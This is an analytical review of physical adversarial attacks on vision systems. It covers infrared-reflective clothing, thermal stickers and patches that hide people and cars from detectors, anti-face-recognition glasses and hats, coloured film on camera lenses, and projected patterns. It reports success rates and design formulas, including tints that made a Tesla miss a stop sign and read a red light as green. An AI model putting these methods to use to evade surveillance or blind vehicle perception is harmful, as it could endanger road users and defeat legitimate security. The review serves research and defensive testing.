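The attack was weakest close to the camera. By the inverse-square law, the lamps light a person at 3 metres about 2.8 times as strongly as at 5 metres, and the dark material no longer appears black. The uncovered head, hands and feet are also easier to see. People moved and changed posture during the trials, but Niu and colleagues broke the results down only by distance, so it is unclear which poses defeated the attack. They expect the attack to suit real surveillance cameras, which usually watch from further away, but this is untested beyond 5 metres, and a more distant figure covers fewer pixels.

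Moving the lamps away from the lens should stop the white parts from lighting up. Niu and colleagues suggest this defence but did not test it. They note that separate lamps take up more room and that objects may block their light.

Reflective clothing can interfere with detection even when nobody intends it to. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a report by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, clothes that make pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic emergency braking. Automotive Dive reports that the cars tested were 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, and that reflective strips hindered some of their systems. The test did not cover infrared surveillance cameras, but it shows that products on sale can have difficulty with reflective material.

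### Heat instead of reflected light

A thermal camera needs no lamp, and the colour of a shirt makes little difference to it. The radiation that leaves an opaque surface is approximately

M = ε σ T⁴ + (1 − ε) σ T_s⁴

T is the temperature of the surface and T_s is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvins, and σ is a constant. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface gives off heat radiation. The second term is the radiation that the surface reflects from its surroundings.

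An attacker can lower T with insulation or lower ε with a thin metal film. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car's surface and about 0.1 for aluminium. Suppose a body panel is at 40 °C and its surroundings are at 10 °C. By the formula, bare paint gives off as much radiation as a perfect emitter at about 35 °C, and film on the same panel as much as one at about 13 °C. The film therefore looks cold although it is as warm as the paint. If the panel and its surroundings are at the same temperature, ε cancels out and the film can't be distinguished from the paint in the thermal image.

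### Stickers on real cars

Zhu and colleagues designed one set of stickers to hide a car from every side. They photographed a real car with a thermal camera with its engine running, wrapped the photographs around a 3D model and optimised the shapes and positions of five stickers on it. They used expectation over transformation, with random errors in cutting, placement and temperature. The attack was white-box and targeted Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector retrained on thermal street scenes.

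For the physical test they filmed two Mercedes-Benz cars in open and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They took 3,688 frames from 30 videos. The success rate is the share of cars in these frames that the detector missed:

| | Optimised stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

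The bare car rules out the possibility that the detector would have missed these cars without any stickers. The random stickers rule out the possibility that any cold patches will hide a warm car by breaking up its outline or covering the engine's heat. If the random stickers covered about as much of the car as the designed ones, the designed stickers must have hidden it through their particular shapes and arrangement.

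An earlier trial on toy cars warmed with hot water shows why both controls matter. The detector missed 84.86% of the toys with optimised stickers, which looks close to the result on real cars, but it also missed 35.37% of those with random stickers and 19.08% of those with none.

The stickers also worked on six detectors that the team had not used to design them, with success rates of 73.35% to 95.80%. These figures come from rendered pictures, since the real cars faced only Faster R-CNN:

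| Detector (simulation) | Optimised | Random | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (used for the design) | 96.3% | 18.3% | 2.1% |
| SSD | 95.8% | 45.8% | 15.3% |
| RetinaNet | 86.8% | 17.1% | 4.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 86.5% | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8% | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| Libra R-CNN | 79.0% | 28.7% | 16.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 73.4% | 24.0% | 18.9% |

YOLOv3 missed half the cars with random stickers, which means much of its 86.5% miss rate with the designed stickers was not due to their design. Against Faster R-CNN, random stickers were roughly three times as effective in simulation as on real cars, so a simulated control can't replace a physical one.

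### An earlier patch and its retests

*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023), a forerunner of the car stickers, describes a patch of insulating material that hid pedestrians from YOLOv3. The method searches for the patch's shape and position together to lower the detector's highest score for the person, while penalising patches that are large or scattered. The penalty for scattered pixels produces a patch that someone could cut out, but it reduced the attack's success rate on simulated pictures from 99.6% to 93.6%.

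Both shape and position mattered. In simulation, the success rate fell to 54% with the best position but an arbitrary shape, to 60% with the best shape in a random position, and to zero when neither was optimised. In physical trials of about 200 frames each, the patch succeeded in 94.67% of frames from the front at 4 metres. The rate dropped to 83.38% at an angle of 30°, 77.25% at 6 metres and 76.70% when the person sat down. A similar patch hid a vehicle from the detector in 696 of 750 frames.

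Later teams got much lower figures from the same method. When Zhu and colleagues adapted it to their simulated car, it fooled Faster R-CNN in 14.97% of cases, fewer than random shapes did. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 23.66% against YOLOv5 on simulated pedestrians. Zhu and colleagues found from the published code that the method designs a new patch for each picture. A patch fitted to one person in one pose can work in a trial close to that pose but fail as a reusable disguise. However, both teams were presenting rival attacks, so they had little reason to make the older method perform as well as it could.

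The detection threshold also affects the comparison. If a patch lowers a person's score from 0.95 to 0.65, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.5. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, therefore re-ran older attacks at many thresholds. A related patch from Wei's group had a simulated success rate of about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 and only 10% at 0.6. Yong and colleagues then tested their own insulating patch on a person walking towards a thermal camera:

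| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

An operator who worries more about missing intruders than about false alarms can choose a low threshold, which would help a great deal against this patch. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the person most of the time.

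### Distance, posture and background

Yong and colleagues' patch worked better from farther away, but other thermal attacks weaken with distance. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, tested a reusable arrangement of cold patches against YOLOv3. The patches fooled the detector in every picture at 4.8 to 6 metres and in 85% at 8.4 metres. Distances in metres are hard to compare across studies, because the number of pixels a person covers also depends on the lens and the sensor's resolution.

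The most thorough trial on people comes from the group that made the car stickers. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed insulating patches inside a coat that looks ordinary from the outside. They filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot and sampled 6,000 frames. At a lenient threshold of 0.7, YOLOv9 missed the wearer in 80.11% of frames indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% when the patches were placed randomly.

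Crossing the arms covers part of the pattern, which cut the success rate for standing volunteers from 81% to 61%. Success also fell quickly beyond 8 metres. On days above about 30 °C, the patches get nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades, as the formula for M predicts. The real coat transferred to other detectors less well than the simulated results for cars might suggest. It fooled YOLOv8 in 50% of frames and DINO, a transformer-based detector, in only 19%. A second coat, designed against three detectors at once, raised these rates to 68% and 57%.

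Background can affect a patch's success as much as posture. Chen and colleagues' general-purpose patch succeeded in 94.45% of frames indoors, 82.42% in fields and 52.78% in city scenes. A version designed for fields succeeded in 91.18% of frames there but 31.03% in the city. The team also built a panel that changes its emissivity electrically so the wearer can switch patterns. Its best result in the city was 56.25%, only slightly better than the fixed general-purpose patch's 52.78%.

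A camera with a day and a night mode needs separate trials in each, and a thermal camera needs its own. Trials in night mode should vary the target's distance from the lamps, and thermal trials should cover hot and cold weather, different backgrounds, and both running and cold engines. Each set of trials needs an undisguised target and one with a random pattern as controls, and should report results at several detection thresholds. A system that combines visible and thermal pictures needs a further set, since *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evade detection in both at once.

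## Infrared-blocking glasses and light-emitting disguises against face recognition

Face recognition software tries to establish who is in a picture, whereas a person detector reports only that somebody is there. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) break the process into four steps: the software finds a face, lines it up using landmarks such as the eyes and nose, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares the list with stored ones. A phone compares the face with its owner's, while a surveillance system may compare each passer-by with thousands of people on a watchlist.

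A disguise can make the software miss the face (a hiding attack) or attach the wrong name to it (an altering attack). Both are presentation attacks, as is holding up a photo or a screen to pass as someone else, but the wearer of a disguise only wants to avoid recognition.

### Infrared for phones, visible light for streets

To unlock with Face ID, an iPhone projects a pattern of near-infrared dots onto the face and photographs them with an infrared camera. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-recognition software, puts the number of dots at more than 30,000 and their wavelength at about 940 nanometres. In systems of this kind the projector and the camera sit slightly apart, so the position of a dot in the picture depends on how far away the skin is:

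shift = f · b / z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the gap between projector and camera, and z is the distance to the skin. If f is 1,000 pixels and b is 2.5 centimetres, for example, a dot on a cheek 30 centimetres away shifts by 83 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 28 centimetres away, shifts by 89. The phone uses thousands of these shifts to build a relief map of the face.

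Most cameras in shops and streets record ordinary video in visible light, and the software compares a flat picture with stored photographs.

Light that reaches the eye through a spectacle lens has to pass through the lens again on its way to the camera. The share that comes back is therefore the square of the share that the lens lets through. The online glasses shop Zenni sells a lens coating, called ID Guard, that reflects up to 80% of near-infrared light, according to Optometric Management's *Zenni Optical launches infrared blocking lens coating*. The table assumes that the other 20% gets through, and the remaining values in it are illustrative:

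| Lens | Visible light that comes back | Near-infrared light that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with the coating | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Ordinary dark sunglasses | 0.15 × 0.15 = 2% | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% |

A phone gets almost no readings from behind the coated lens. A daylight camera records the eyes about as well as through any other clear lens, because its infrared-cut filter would have blocked the infrared light that the coating reflects. Dark sunglasses hide the eyes from a daylight camera but let most of the phone's dots through.

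When a surveillance camera is in night mode, the coated lenses look black in its infrared picture, but the forehead, nose, mouth and jaw stay visible.

### What the makers promise

Zenni Optical's launch announcement calls the coating "a shield for your face", but the company's product page says only that it "may help disrupt certain infrared detection methods". Doud (2025), writing for the technology site Techlicious, reports that Zenni originally developed the coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors, not to protect privacy.

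A smaller maker, Reflectacles, advertises lenses that appear black on infrared cameras and block Face ID and infrared iris scanning, day and night. Some of its frames also reflect infrared light back towards the camera in low light, according to Reflectacles' *Frame info*. The retro-reflective clothing in Niu and colleagues' night-time attack works the same way.

By July 2026 a growing number of brands were selling such glasses, among them Solir Optics of New York State, according to PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026). The headline is overstated, since most surveillance cameras do not use infrared light by day.

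The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, calls such patterned clothing "mostly security theater". He argues that nobody has a reason to trust these products without serious testing, and that even one that passes a test may stop working when the software changes. Both points apply equally to glasses.

### What the product tests found

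In October 2025, 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reported a hands-on test of ID Guard. Face ID would not unlock an iPhone for the wearer, whose eyes came out black in infrared photographs. 404 Media judged that an ordinary daylight photograph still had a good chance of producing a match in a face database. These results are expected from the optics, but 404 Media gave no match rate for daylight photographs.

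A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* walked past an Imou home security camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in each of several products. Reflectacles glasses blocked face login on the reviewer's iPhone and on a colleague's Windows computer, but the Imou camera still sent its "human detected" alert. A body with no visible face could trigger that alert, so it is poor evidence of whether the glasses work against face recognition in video.

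The patterned clothing did better against this camera. Every garment from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo evaded it, but a second program that detects human poses still found the wearer. The review doesn't mention repeating the walks or testing a garment with an ordinary busy pattern, so it is hard to tell how much the special patterns contributed.

The only test specifically of video surveillance comes from IPVM, a trade publication that tests security cameras, and CaraComp describes it in two blog posts. IPVM tested infrared-blocking sunglasses against five video-based recognition systems, and all five still matched the wearer. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) adds that a $25 pair of plain sunglasses performed the same. CaraComp sells face recognition and has an interest in this result, but the optics support it, since both pairs are dark in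 visible light and the infrared coating adds nothing in daylight.

The plain sunglasses are a valuable control. If the systems had failed to match people in the expensive pair, the plain pair would have shown whether the coating or just the dark glass was responsible. But five systems is a small sample. If 45% of all such systems were vulnerable, a random sample of five would still include no vulnerable systems about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

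CaraComp also says that matches fell by about 90% under infrared light, but not who measured this or on what system. The same post describes a test at 850 nanometres in which the glasses hid no more of the face than sunglasses would in low light. These claims are hard to reconcile, and neither is a good basis for judging how well the glasses work against night-vision cameras.

### Infrared lights on goggles and caps

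Other inventors have tried adding light to the picture instead of blocking it with lenses. IAPP's *Privacy visor blocks facial recognition* (2013) described battery-powered goggles, made by two professors in Japan, with infrared lights that put visual noise over key areas of the face.

*Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used small infrared lights attached to a cap. An algorithm calculated which pattern of light on the face would mislead the recognition software, and the lights reproduced it. People nearby noticed nothing. The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of over 70%, is the share of cases in which the algorithm found a misleading pattern that infrared lights could produce. It is not the share of people who walked past a camera unrecognised, which would be much harder to achieve.

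The cap is now mainly of historical interest. Its designers aimed it at the recognition models of 2018, and it works only if the camera records enough near-infrared light. Petrelli and colleagues built infrared-emitting glasses that failed in daylight with one of their cameras, which an infrared-cut filter in that camera would explain. An ultraviolet version of the glasses fooled the software under a range of lighting conditions, but only in informal tests on the researchers themselves.

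### From 120 ideas to seven disguises

Petrelli and colleagues started by asking what people would do if they did not want to be recognised, whereas most designers of adversarial disguises start from a known weakness of the software. In a two-hour workshop, six product designers came up with 120 ideas. The team reduced these to 50 concepts, made rough versions of most and tried them on in front of a camera. A disguise passed only if it defeated every combination of camera and software, and 19 did.

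Every successful disguise hid both the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks and false features that left them uncovered failed. The researchers concluded that the software relied on this part of the face much more than on the mouth and chin. Commercial systems may differ, since all five in IPVM's test matched people in dark glasses.

The 19 successes led to seven disguises that volunteers could wear comfortably:

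- three snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses;
- a pair of safety goggles, included because a researcher in dusty goggles had been unable to unlock a phone;
- glasses that shine light at the camera;
- a "halo hat", which floods the face with white light from under the brim;
- a "rainbow hat", which throws moving coloured lights onto the face.

The glasses emit visible light because the ultraviolet and infrared versions were too bulky to wear. Petrelli and colleagues later called it a mistake to put comfort first, and suspect that the original versions would have worked much better. The trial therefore doesn't show how well infrared lights work on people who are walking around.

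There were 11 conditions, including a walk with no disguise and two for each light-emitting disguise (switched on and switched off). The "off" condition is a good control because it separates the effect of the light from the effect of the hat or the frame.

### Where the camera hangs

In the first trial, 14 white participants walked past three cameras. One was at face height, as at a passport gate. Another hung above a door in a corridor lit by a row of spotlights. The third was high in the corner of a hall with a 4-metre ceiling, like a typical surveillance camera. The researchers analysed the videos with two face recognition models, Facenet512 and VGG-Face, in the free software package DeepFace.

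At the gate, both models recognised everyone who wore no disguise. In the hall and the corridor, VGG-Face never got above 70% in any condition, so it failed to recognise at least 5 of the 14 people even without a disguise. Facenet512 exceeded 70% on undisguised faces in both places, but did so with very few of the disguises.

As a person walks towards the hall camera, their face gets larger in the image, but the camera sees it from a steeper angle. If the camera hangs 4 metres up and the person's eyes are at 1.6 metres, the angle is about 22° from 6 metres away, but the face covers few pixels. At 2 metres the face is large, but the angle is 50° and the brow may hide part of the eyes. In the corridor, the spotlights made the light on each face change from step to step.

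These failures make the disguises hard to judge. Let A₀ be the share of people the system recognises without a disguise and A₁ the share it recognises with one. If the disguise never helps recognition, the share of failures that it accounts for is

(A₀ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

Suppose a disguise lowers recognition to 40% at both the gate and the hall, so the wearer goes unrecognised 60% of the time in each place. At the gate, where A₀ is 100%, the disguise accounts for 0.6/0.6, or all, of the failures. In the hall, if A₀ is only 50%, it accounts for 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The wearer might credit the disguise in both places, but the camera's position causes most of the failures in the hall.

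With 14 people, a fall from 50% to about 40% is also a difference of only one or two people, which could easily be chance. Rankings are unstable at this sample size. In the corridor, the snood with lines was one of the few disguises that failed against Facenet512, yet in the larger trial at the gate it was the most effective disguise in 2023 for white participants.

Commercial systems have trouble with camera placement too. IPVM (2023) filmed hundreds of walks past eight manufacturers' products, with the camera tilted down slightly, moderately or steeply, and also in low light and under infrared lamps. According to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions*, the products differed widely and often fell short of the 99% accuracy that vendors advertise. IPVM's Mert Karakaya attributed this largely to how the cameras capture images, and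 pointed to a 2022 US government test that traced most errors to image capture.

### Results by disguise and ethnicity

For the larger trial, in July 2023, Petrelli and colleagues kept only the gate, where a failure is most informative about the disguise. They recruited 39 people: 22 white participants from Europe and the Middle East, 9 participants from India (whom they call brown), and 8 black participants from Nigeria. Each person walked towards the camera in all 11 conditions, which gave 429 clips.

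The team ran every clip through 54 configurations of DeepFace, combining three face detectors, six models that turn a face into a list of numbers, and three ways of measuring the distance between two lists. The database held one good portrait of each participant. The software examined two frames per second and gave each clip the name that came up most often.

In January 2024 the researchers ran the same videos through three newer models. The table shows the share of people correctly recognised, with the 2023 result before the arrow and the 2024 result after it:

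| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Halo hat, off | 82% → 91% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Halo hat, on | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Rainbow hat, off | 64% → 100% | 78% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
| Rainbow hat, on | 68% → 76% | 89% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Light-emitting glasses, off | 73% → 86% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 100% |
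| Light-emitting glasses, on | 59% → 73% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |

Each figure in the table comes from the configuration that did best on that disguise and group. A real system has to use one configuration for everybody, so the table overstates how well the software would work in practice, as Petrelli and colleagues acknowledge. Several configurations recognised nobody wearing a snood.

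In 2023 the plain fabric and the goggles prevented recognition better than any of the electronic disguises. The light-emitting glasses reduced the number of white participants recognised from 22 to 13, but most of that reduction came from wearing the glasses rather than from their light. With the glasses switched off, the number was 16. The rainbow hat's lights made no useful difference that year.

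The halo hat is the exception. Its light cut the number of white participants recognised from 18 to 12 in 2023, and from 20 to 10 with the newer models. Petrelli and colleagues explain that the glare erases the nose and the outline of a pale face. This could happen because the pixel equation caps values at 255. If the light is strong enough to give a perfectly white surface a value of 500, skin that reflects 60% of it would reach 300 and be capped, and nearby features would merge. Skin that reflects 20% would have a value of 100 and keep its detail.

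Their table does not support their further claim that the hat makes black faces easier to recognise. The software recognised 6 of the 8 black participants with the halo hat switched on, compared with 7 when it was switched off or not worn. The rainbow hat's lights raised the count from 5 to 6 in 2023, but a difference of one person in a group of eight is far too small to support a conclusion. The gaps between ethnic groups without a disguise are also too small, since the best configurations missed one brown participant, one black participant and no white ones.

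The team also fitted a statistical model to the results of one leading configuration from 2023. Compared with black participants, the odds of correct recognition were about 1.8 times as high for brown participants and about 0.6 times as high for white participants, after allowing for disguise and gender. The reported p-values are too small to come from 429 clips, so the analysis must have used smaller units, probably single frames. Frames from the same walk resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

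Petrelli and colleagues suspect that the newer models did worst on disguised white participants because that group was larger, which gives each face more near neighbours. This explanation assumes that the software mainly confused people with others of their own ethnicity, but many of its mistakes crossed ethnic lines. In 2023 it most often misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man. It made this mistake 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. There were ten times as many disguised clips, so the rate rose by a factor of about 1.7. A disguise that causes this kind of error protects its wearer by directing suspicion at someone else.

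### Newer software and a larger database

The table is consistent with Schneier's warning about updates. The snood with lines hid 82% of white participants from the best software in the 2023 trial, but only 24% from the best in 2024. In the earlier tests, the software often failed to find a face behind the fabric. The strongest of the newer models, QMagFace, works better on poor pictures, and its developers pair it with a different program for finding faces.

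But a database of 39 people makes recognition easy. Petrelli and colleagues therefore added photographs of 3,000 strangers and repeated the test with a single configuration of QMagFace. These are the results for white participants:

| Disguise | 39 people in the database | With 3,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 62% | 20% |
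| Goggles | 50% | 24% |
| Halo hat, on | 32% | 24% |
| Light-emitting glasses, on | 55% | 57% |
| Rainbow hat, on | 57% | 65% |

The extra faces hardly affected undisguised participants, but they restored much of the snoods' effect. A likely reason is that covering part of a face moves its list of numbers away from the list for the wearer's portrait. The wearer may still be the nearest match among 39 candidates, but a stranger is more often nearer among 3,000. Goggles had an even larger effect on the brown participants, and recognition fell from 6 of the 9 people to 1.

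The small rises in the last two rows do not necessarily mean that the software recognised those faces more often. Suppose that it finds ten faces in a clip, matches four to the right person and five to the same wrong person, and cannot match the last. The wrong name wins by five votes to four. If two of those five wrong votes go to a stranger in the larger database instead, the right name wins with the same four votes.

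Commercial products may have the same weakness. Biometric Update reports that some products in IPVM's 2023 ranking did well with small watchlists but struggled with a database of nearly 2,500 faces. Adding more pictures of the same person does not always help. When Petrelli and colleagues added four video stills of each participant to their original database, recognition of undisguised faces got about 20% worse.

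They used free software so that the participants' videos never left their own computer, and they expected commercial systems to perform better. They filmed with a high-quality webcam because the surveillance cameras available to them would export only compressed video. To check how realistic their test was, they compared their results without disguises, 88 to 100%, with the 89% that a commercial system achieved in a police trial in London in 2022. The figures are close, but the commercial system picked faces out of a street crowd and matched them against watchlists of 1,000 and 10,000 people.

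## Coloured film on the lens, projected patterns and flickering lamps

An infrared-cut filter can't stop attacks that use visible light, because the camera needs that light to take a picture. An attacker can stick coloured film on the lens, project a pattern onto the object, or light the object with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice.

### Why film on the lens becomes a soft tint

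A dot of coloured film on a lens appears in the picture as a blurred, translucent tint. The lens focuses on objects metres away and the film touches the glass, so the film is far out of focus. Each point in the scene sends light to the whole opening of the lens, and the dot blocks only part of it. If the dot covers a quarter of the opening, three quarters of the light from that point still reaches the sensor. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, found that below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the tint fainter but no sharper.

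They describe the effect on a pixel with a blending formula:

p′ = (1 − α) · p + α · γ, where α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

Here p is the pixel's value without the film, p′ is its value with the film, and γ is the colour of the tint. The opacity α is highest at the centre of the tint and fades outwards. The variable d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius, and β sets how abruptly the opacity falls off at the edge. For example, if a red tint (200, 40, 40) with a maximum opacity of 0.3 lies over a grey area (100, 100, 100), the camera records (130, 82, 82) at the centre. One radius from the centre, α is 0.11 and the camera records (111, 93, 93). With β = 1, the tint is almost gone at two radii.

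This limits the attacker to a few blurred tints in printable colours. Li and colleagues therefore photographed real dots first and fitted the formula to them, so their search would consider only tints they could make. They then placed six dots one at a time, trying 2,025 positions and 10 colours for each. They targeted ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in a white-box attack. The same sticker had to work on any object of one kind, from many angles.

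In the physical test, a camera with a sticker filmed five videos of 1,000 frames each. A trial is one frame:

| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Got that label | Got another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
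| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 24.3% | 33.0% |

The targeted success rate averages about 53%. The abstract's figure of 49.6% comes from a simulation with ten dots. Counting any wrong label as a success raises the rate to 73%, but the sticker did not necessarily cause all of those errors, since the classifier also got 15% of keyboards and 36% of street signs wrong on ordinary test photographs without a sticker. In those photographs it never called a keyboard a mouse or a street sign a guitar pick, so the targeted rate is better evidence that the dots worked as intended.

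### Hiding stop signs and nothing else

A detector reports many objects at once, and film on the lens can disturb all of them. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), in *The Translucent Patch*, set out to hide stop signs while the detector went on finding cars, people and traffic lights. Their search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the detector's confidence in stop signs;
- the overlap between the predicted and the true outlines of stop signs;
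- the change in its confidence in everything else;
- the distance between the film's colours and those a printer can produce.

The first term got 74% of the weight and the third only 10%. The attack was white-box, against the detector YOLOv5.

For the physical test, the team put the film on a webcam and filmed a screen that was playing driving videos. The table shows the share of objects that the detector missed, out of those it found without any film:

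| Film | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight designed tints | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Eight random tints | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random film is the most useful control. Compared with it, the designed film doubled the share of missed stop signs and hardly affected anything else. The plain films hid far more stop signs but nearly blocked the camera's view.

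Zolfi and colleagues also noticed that in most scenes with the designed film, the detector found the stop sign only very late. The 42% average does not show this delay. A car that recognises the sign only when it is near may have too little time to brake.

In simulation, the film also worked on detectors that the team had not used to design it. It lowered average precision (a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms) on stop signs from 94% to 55% for Faster R-CNN and from 82% to 57% for the older YOLOv2.

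The team also put plain film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green. With red film, the car did not detect a stop sign. Film that covers the whole lens is a filter, the F in the pixel equation, so it multiplies each colour by the fraction it passes instead of blending in a tint. If cyan film passes 10% of red light and 90% of green and blue, a red lamp recorded as (220, 40, 30) becomes (22, 36, 27), which has more green than red. This was a demonstration without a success rate, and the results for plain film on the webcam suggest that the car may have failed to detect much else.

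### A single strip

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaced the dots with one translucent strip across the lens. This black-box attack counts as successful if the detector misses a traffic sign or mislabels it. Indoors, it succeeded in 78.16% of frames showing two identical signs and 96.31% of frames showing two different ones. Outdoors, with real road signs, it succeeded in 88.31%.

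These rates are much higher than Zolfi and colleagues' 42%, but the task was easier because any error counted and the strip did not have to leave detection of other objects unaffected. Success also varied erratically with distance. For the same signs, it was 93% at 5.8 metres, 45% at 7 metres and 89% at 8.2 metres.

The simulations indicate how much the design of the strip matters. The search designed a strip separately for each picture and stopped as soon as one worked. With a wide, half-opaque strip, it always succeeded, after about five tries on average, so almost any such strip would work. With a strip as narrow and faint as the one in the indoor tests, it succeeded on 94% of pictures and needed about 82 tries.

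All these attacks require somebody to touch the lens, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest could happen in the supply chain. Cleaning or inspecting the lens would end the attack. Software might also find the film by averaging many frames, because the tint stays in the same place while the scenery moves. Zolfi and colleagues recommend research on anomaly detection and sensor checks, but neither they nor Li and colleagues measured how well a defence works. The models tested are several years old, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current systems would do.

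### How a projector corrects for the surface

A projector can change how an object looks without anyone touching the object or the camera. However, a pattern that fools a classifier as a digital image usually fails when an attacker simply projects it, because the paint, the room's light and the projector itself all alter the colours. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built these changes into the search. Their method, OPAD, predicts each pixel of the photograph as

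g = V · M(f) + b

Here f is the colour the attacker sends to the projector, and M is the projector's response curve, which turns this input into brightness. V is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how much red, green and blue the camera records for each unit of red, green and blue light. It also accounts for the colour of the surface, so it differs from pixel to pixel. The last term, b, is what the camera records from all other light. The attacker estimates these quantities by photographing the object under a few known patterns.

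A projector cannot subtract light, so the attacker first lights the object with an even grey, and the pattern then makes some parts brighter than this and others darker. The surface also limits which changes are possible. Suppose the projector at full brightness adds 100 units of green to a white patch but only 10 to a red one. Adding 20 units would take a fifth of full brightness on the white patch, but twice full brightness on the red one, which the projector cannot produce.

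Gnanasambandam and colleagues made 16 targeted white-box attacks on each of four objects. Of the 64 attacks, 31 succeeded: 16 on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Shiny surfaces are difficult to attack because they reflect the light like a mirror, and strongly coloured ones are difficult because one colour channel is already near its maximum.

In another test, the team tried to make a classifier give a book 15 different wrong labels. OPAD succeeded with 10. An earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole picture succeeded with only 3 of those 10 and none of the others.

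### Why daylight washes the pattern out

Ambient light enters the equation through b, and when it is strong the camera lowers its exposure, which weakens the projected pattern in the image. Suppose that in a dim room a white surface gets a pixel value of 50 from the room's lights and up to 50 from the projector. Outdoors, the ambient light might be 20 times as strong, which would give 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 at the same exposure. To bring this back to 100, the camera has to cut its exposure to about a tenth, which leaves the projector contributing less than 5. The same limit applies to the infrared attacks on traffic signs.

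Tiliwalidi and colleagues write that OPAD works only at night. Gnanasambandam and colleagues demonstrated it outdoors on a metal stop sign, which a classifier labelled as a 30 km/h limit, but they give no success rate for different levels of daylight. On a stop sign, the attack still worked after a 30° change in the camera's position and several changes in sensor gain. It failed when the camera zoomed out too far or when high gain saturated many pixels.

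People can also see the pattern. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that OPAD cannot be unnoticeable, because a faint pattern would not survive the losses on the way to the camera. They propose two defences, which they did not test: keeping an object's key features close to saturation, or constantly lighting it with a pattern of the defender's own.

### One projection for many viewpoints

Later projector attacks used fainter patterns, but each was designed for a single camera position. A newer method, *VIPA*, by Han, Deng and Huang (2026), designs one pattern for many positions.

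The attacker first photographs the object from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns. Software uses these pictures to build a 3D model out of small flat blobs, each with its own position, colour and roughness. The model can then predict how a new pattern would look from any of the viewpoints. For an untargeted attack, the search looks for the projection x that gives the lowest value of

(1/18) · Σ_v Σ_k w_k · z_k( I(x, v) )

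I(x, v) is the predicted photograph from viewpoint v, z_k is the raw score that classifier k gives to the correct label, and w_k is that classifier's weight. This is expectation over transformation with measured viewpoints instead of random distortions. If the pattern is still too visible when the predicted attack works with enough confidence, the search takes a step that makes the pattern fainter.

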